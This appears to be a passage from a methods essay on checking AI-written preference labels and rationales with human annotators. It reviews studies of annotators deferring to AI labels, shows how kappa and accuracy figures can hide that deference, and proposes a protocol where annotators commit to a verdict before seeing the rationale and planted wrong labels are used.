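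The two checks work well together. Annotators could estimate how many false details the filter lets through by checking each claim in 300 of the 4,436 rationales against the clips, which would take a small fraction of the work of checking them all.

### What human-written rationales would add

An acceptance rate of 79% is hard to interpret without knowing how often annotators accept rationales written by careful people under the same rule. If that rate is 80%, the labelling models are doing about as well as could be expected, but if it is 97%, they have a serious weakness. Few validation studies include human-written rationales, so the human rate is usually unknown.

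Researchers often collect human-written explanations anyway. Islam and Song, for example, required their crowd workers to explain each choice in at least 20 words. A study could mix such explanations with AI rationales and ask new annotators to accept or reject each one. Detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 78% and 90% would take about 140 rationales of each kind, by the formula used earlier for comparing media.

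Annotators shouldn't know who wrote each rationale. In the experiment with Queneau's passages, the 556 human participants picked GPT-4's version 48% of the time when the authorship labels were correct and 62% when they were swapped. Length needs attention too, because people tend to write a sentence or two where a model writes several paragraphs, and annotators may reward the extra detail.

Zhang and Su used human reasons differently, as a list of points that a rationale should cover. Each of the five original annotators had recorded a main reason for every choice. The new reviewers voted on an AI rationale, then saw these reasons and judged whether the rationale covered each one. The rationales from the structured rubric covered 104 of 160 reasons (65%), and those written without a rubric covered 25 (16%). Reviewers almost always found the structured-rubric rationales reasonable, even though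 these left out about a third of the annotators' main reasons. An acceptance vote doesn't measure such omissions well, because a reader who sees only the rationale may not think of the missing point.

The original annotators had reviewed 12 pairs in a similar way and judged that the structured rationales covered only 19 of 60 reasons (32%). The difference may be partly due to the choice of pairs. People may also be more demanding when they judge whether a text captures a reason they gave themselves. A study that measures coverage should therefore state whether the judges wrote the reasons.

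AI rationales may be better than human ones. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that crowdworkers often preferred GPT-3's explanations to those that other crowdworkers had written for existing datasets. Human rationales also aren't a standard of faithfulness, since people can be wrong about why they made a choice. Authorship labels changed many human verdicts on Queneau's passages, and a participant swayed by a label might have sincerely believed they were judging the quality of the writing.

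## Experiments on annotators who see the AI's label or reasons

An annotator who sees the AI's label before judging a pair may agree with it because it is right or because the AI chose it. If a validation study can't separate the two, its accuracy figure partly measures deference, the tendency to adopt the AI's verdict instead of forming one's own. Several experiments have measured deference, and it varies a good deal with the task and with what annotators are shown.

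### Three ways to run the check

In blind judgement, annotators see neither the AI label nor the rationale. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) used this procedure to check an AI judge that scored people's work on three tasks. Three raters who had not seen the judge's scores used its rubrics to score a random sample. Annotators in such a study cannot defer to the AI, but they may still agree with it because they use the same rubric or make the same mistake.

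Other studies ask annotators to confirm a label they can see. In *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026), two annotators saw a model's answer to a question, the correct answer, and an AI judge's decision on whether the model was right, then marked that decision as correct or incorrect. Across 300 decisions, they agreed with the judge 95.8% of the time and with each other 93.7%. The paper concludes that the judge is as consistent with people as they are with each other.

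Those percentages imply 25 rejections among 600 votes. The annotators disagreed on 19 decisions and both rejected only three. The published kappa of 0.87 measures their agreement on whether the model's answer was correct. Coding the same votes as "confirm" or "reject" gives a kappa of about 0.21, so the two hardly agreed on which decisions were wrong. The judge may well be as accurate as the study claims, since the annotators could see the correct answer. But two people who confirmed nearly everything that looked plausible would have produced similar figures.

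In the third procedure, annotators judge a pair after reading the AI's rationale, so they see its argument as well as its verdict. The Omni-Preference check may have worked this way.

### When people see only the label

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers, who assigned themes to excerpts from recorded community conversations. In the main part, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts about vaccination and the pandemic in New York, choosing from 20 themes. A control group saw only the excerpt. Three other groups also saw GPT-4's suggested themes, as plain text, as text marked as coming from an AI, or already highlighted in the interface.

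In the control group, which saw no suggestions, a majority of annotators applied 40% of the themes GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, a majority applied 81% to 87%, and telling annotators that an AI had made the suggestions didn't prevent the increase. All five annotators applied 8% of GPT-4's themes in the control group and 38% when the interface had already highlighted them. The same GPT-4 labels had an average F1 score of 0.47 against the control group's majority labels and 0.79 against the majority labels of annotators who had seen the suggestions as text. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and unwarranted labels.

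Some of this increase may come from suggestions reminding annotators of themes they had overlooked, rather than from deference, since several themes can fit one excerpt. There was no independent answer key, so Schroeder and colleagues can't say how many of the additional labels were improvements. The size of the effect may not carry over to preference pairs, which have only two or three possible verdicts and so leave less to overlook. Annotators also took longer with the suggestions, spending 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with about 54 without them, although part of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

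*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), a much smaller study, found that seeing the model's labels had almost no effect on agreement. Two annotators checked a model's emotion labels on 40 texts, and their agreement with the model and with each other was between 70% and 80%. When they later labelled without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer. A study with two annotators and 40 texts could easily miss a moderate effect.

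In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted four kinds of error. People caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they had to apply the reporting rules to spot.

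The experiment had no blind group, so it isn't clear how many of the missed errors were due to deference. Someone who misunderstands the rules would probably extract the wrong number unaided too. Each kind of error also appeared in only one or a few tables, and some tables were harder than others. Still, the gap between 82% and 31% is a reason not to test annotators only with obvious mistakes.

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants who had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a label rejected fewer labels, both right and wrong. Participants with a favourable view of AI accepted more of the wrong labels. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't improve accuracy, and it made no real difference whether the first three labels were all right or all wrong.

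### When people also see the reasons

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations help people notice when an AI is wrong. They used three datasets and an AI about as accurate as the participants. Working with the AI improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

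*Arguments that Alter Minds* measured the effect of a written argument on its own. Raters judged how plausible an answer to a commonsense question was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). There were 100 questions, each with its correct answer and one incorrect answer, and GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each of the 200 answers. For each answer, the researchers collected five ratings with the supporting argument, five with the opposing one and five with both, for a total of 3,000. They compared these with ratings from an earlier study without arguments. The two sets of ratings came from different people, so the changes are differences between groups, not individuals changing their minds.

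| Mean rating | Social questions, correct answer | Social questions, incorrect answer | General questions, correct answer | General questions, incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.10 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| Argument for the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Argument against it | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both arguments | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Supporting arguments made incorrect answers seem more plausible but correct ones less so. The researchers suggest that readers become suspicious when someone argues for an obviously correct answer. Opposing arguments had the largest effect, lowering the ratings of correct answers by more than a point.

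A rationale for a preference label usually praises one answer and criticises the other. When the label is wrong, the rationale supports the incorrect answer and argues against the correct one. On the social questions, raters gave the incorrect answer 2.81 when it came with a supporting argument and the correct answer 2.72 when it came with an opposing one. Without any arguments, the incorrect answer trailed by 1.76 points. On the general questions, the correct answer's lead shrank from 1.94 points to 0.42. The raters judged each answer separately, and people who can compare both may be harder to sway. But these were common-sense questions, which people can answer without an AI's help.

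*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) separated the parts of an AI's output to find which ones mislead people. Raters checked whether sentences written by a chatbot were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Ten separate groups of about 72 people saw different combinations of these, or none of them. The main results concern 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's confidence was low and its verdict was right only about 60% of the time.

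Unaided raters were right on 71.3% of the sentences that the fact-checker got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. Raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdicts were right on 86% of the sentences it got right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters on those it got wrong. Raters who saw only search results and quotations did better than unaided raters where the fact-checker was right (79.3%) and no worse where it was wrong (64.0%). Showing another group two opposing arguments, one for each verdict, avoided over-reliance but gave no measurable benefit.

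The effects changed with practice. In a later round, raters from the same pool had become more accurate on their own, and quotations no longer helped them. Showing them the full output with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than raters who worked unaided. Annotators in validation studies are often experienced or specially trained, so they may have the least to gain from the AI's reasoning.

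### What deference does to accuracy and kappa

An example shows how far deference can distort the published numbers. Suppose the AI label is right on 75% of pairs, there are no ties, and each person independently finds the better answer 82.7% of the time, the accuracy implied by a kappa of 0.428. A blind vote matches the AI label when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.75 \times 0.827 + 0.25 \times 0.173 = 0.663$$

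Now suppose annotators see the label and adopt it without further thought in 30% of their judgements. A single vote then matches it with probability

$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.663 = 0.764$$

The effect on kappa depends on whether annotators defer to the AI on the same pairs. Each annotator may defer on a different random set of pairs, or all of them may defer on the same 30%, perhaps because the rationales for those pairs are especially persuasive.

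| | Single votes that match the AI label | Majorities of three that match it | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind judgement | 66% | 71% | 0.43 |
| Deference at random | 76% | 82% | 0.44 |
| Everyone defers on the same pairs | 76% | 80% | 0.60 |

When each annotator defers to the AI on a random set of pairs, measured accuracy rises by 11 points but kappa hardly changes, because two effects nearly cancel. Two annotators both defer on 9% of pairs, where they always agree. On another 42%, only one defers, and they agree 66% of the time, compared with 71% when neither defers. If all annotators defer on the same pairs, the second effect disappears and kappa rises to 0.60, which looks like better annotation.

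Kappa rises as annotators defer more to the AI, even when they defer at random. At 60% deference, it would be 0.59. This fits *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), in which people who read a model's explanations agreed more with its labels and with each other. Kappa can't reliably detect deference, because a kappa of 0.60 could equally come from careful annotators working on easier pairs, and a kappa of 0.44 is possible even with a good deal of deference.

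A blind comparison group can reveal it. If $b$ is the share of blind votes that match the AI label and $s$ the share among annotators who see it, the rate of deference is

$$d = \frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

In the example this is $(0.764 - 0.663)/(1 - 0.663)$, or 30%. The formula counts all additional agreement as deference, including cases where the label helped someone spot a real mistake. Reliably detecting the difference between 66% and 76% would take about 310 votes in each group, so a study of 300 pairs with several annotators could collect enough votes by assigning some of the annotators to each group.

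### What annotators gain from a rationale

Blind annotators also make mistakes, some of which a rationale would prevent. Suppose a question asks why a cook in a 40-minute video threw away her first batch of dough. Answer A is that she forgot the salt, and answer B is that the dough had risen too long. She mentions the salt once, in the 31st minute. Annotators who skim the video may miss it, and all four may choose B. If the AI's rationale for A cites the 31st minute, anyone can check it in a few seconds.

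Blind judgement would record this pair as an AI error, so for long recordings the blind figure may understate how good the labels are.

Some experimental evidence supports giving people this kind of help. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) selected questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence. The questions came from tests of knowledge, factual accuracy, reading of long texts and detection of deception. Participants answered 28.4% correctly without help and 38.3% when they saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

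For validation, the source of the gain matters more than its overall size. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were correct and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where they were wrong. The model alone was right on 37.7% of the same questions, so the assisted participants did barely better than someone who copied its answers. People who become more accurate by adopting the AI's correct answers produce better labels but are of little use for finding its mistakes.

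Xu and colleagues also tried breaking each question into smaller ones and asking people only about the parts the model was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not improve it on detecting deception. The researchers suspect that the smaller questions covered a conversation's topic but not whether the AI in it was being deceptive. Like the results with quotations in the DeepMind experiment, these results suggest that help works best when it directs people to something they can check. For a video, that could be a list of relevant moments without a verdict, like the one the PlaylistEval workers received.

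### Blind verdict first, then the rationale

A study can collect independent judgements and still benefit from the AI's rationale if annotators commit to a verdict before seeing the rationale. Psychologists have long used this arrangement, known as the judge-advisor system, to study how people take advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made a prediction about a person and rated their confidence, then read an AI's prediction and explanation and made a second prediction. To show that they had read the explanation, they also had to identify which features it mentioned. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which requiring a first decision reduced over-reliance on the AI.

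Adapted to preference pairs, the procedure would be as follows.

1. Shuffle the two answers separately for each annotator, and change the letters in the rationale to match.
2. Show the prompt, any image or recording, and both answers. The annotator records a verdict and a level of confidence, which the software then locks.
3. Show the AI label and its rationale, with both answers and the first verdict still on the screen.
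4. Ask the annotator to keep or change the verdict and to name the detail that decided it.
5. Collect the vote on whether the rationale is acceptable.
6. In a random minority of cases, show a deliberately wrong label in step 3, with a rationale that argues for it.

Shuffling the answers matters because models and people can share a position bias. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) found that an AI labeller agreed with people on 63% of pairs when the better answer came first and on 69% when it came second. People in Broukhim and colleagues' experiment also favoured the second answer. If annotators saw the answers in the same order as the labelling model, some of their agreement would come from this shared bias.

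In step 4, annotators give the deciding detail whether or not they change the verdict. Requiring an explanation only for changes would discourage annotators from making them, just as Beck and colleagues' participants rejected fewer labels when rejection meant more work.

The first verdict has to stay visible because people are bad at remembering their choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot answers and then justify some of their choices. On four of each person's 20 pairs, the justification page secretly displayed the rejected answer under a heading that identified it as their choice. Participants didn't object in 91% of these 200 cases. One had chosen an answer linking the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. This person was then shown the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

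The participants could no longer see both answers side by side, and some may have noticed the swap without mentioning it. Some of their justifications still described the answer they had originally picked. Even so, the experiment shows that a written reason is weak evidence that an annotator held the stated preference. Asking annotators to explain why they confirmed an AI label therefore doesn't rule out deference.

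*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) calls uncritical confirmation the "rubber-stamp effect" and recommends planting wrong labels and rewarding annotators who find them. Planting wrong labels also reduces the number of votes needed to detect deference. In the earlier example, a blind annotator picks the wrong answer on 17% of pairs, while one who defers to the AI's label 30% of the time would pick it on 42% of pairs with a planted wrong label. Detecting that difference takes about 50 votes in each group, compared with 310 for ordinary pairs.

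The experiment's designers must know which answer is better before they deliberately show annotators a wrong label. Reversing AI labels at random would make some of them right, because a quarter of the labels in the example are already wrong. Designers could use pairs on which earlier blind annotators were unanimous, but those tend to be easy, and people probably defer more when they are unsure. Answers with a small deliberate flaw, like those in VideoJudge, could provide harder cases.

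The harder cases are worth the effort because missed errors on close pairs may do the most damage. Wu reversed 30% of the labels before training reward models. One reward model changed its preference on about 40% of test pairs when the reversed pairs had the smallest score margins, compared with 23% when they had the largest.

The accuracy of the AI labels should be measured against the locked first verdicts on ordinary pairs, excluding the planted ones. Changes made after annotators see the rationale should be counted separately. If an annotator cites a checkable detail, such as the salt in the 31st minute, another person can look at that moment and decide whether the change was justified. A reason based on taste can't be checked this way, and the first verdict is then the better record of the annotator's preference.

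Even justified changes of verdict can make the AI look too accurate, because its rationales support only its own labels. In the example, majorities of three match the AI label on 71% of pairs, and the label's true accuracy is 75%. If the rationales corrected every pair on which the majority was wrong and the AI right, and misled nobody, the match would rise to 77%. This is higher than the true accuracy because it includes the 2% of pairs on which people and the AI are both wrong, which the rationales do not correct. Builders could find some of these errors by also showing annotators an argument for the other answer on a sample of pairs where the first verdict agreed with the AI.
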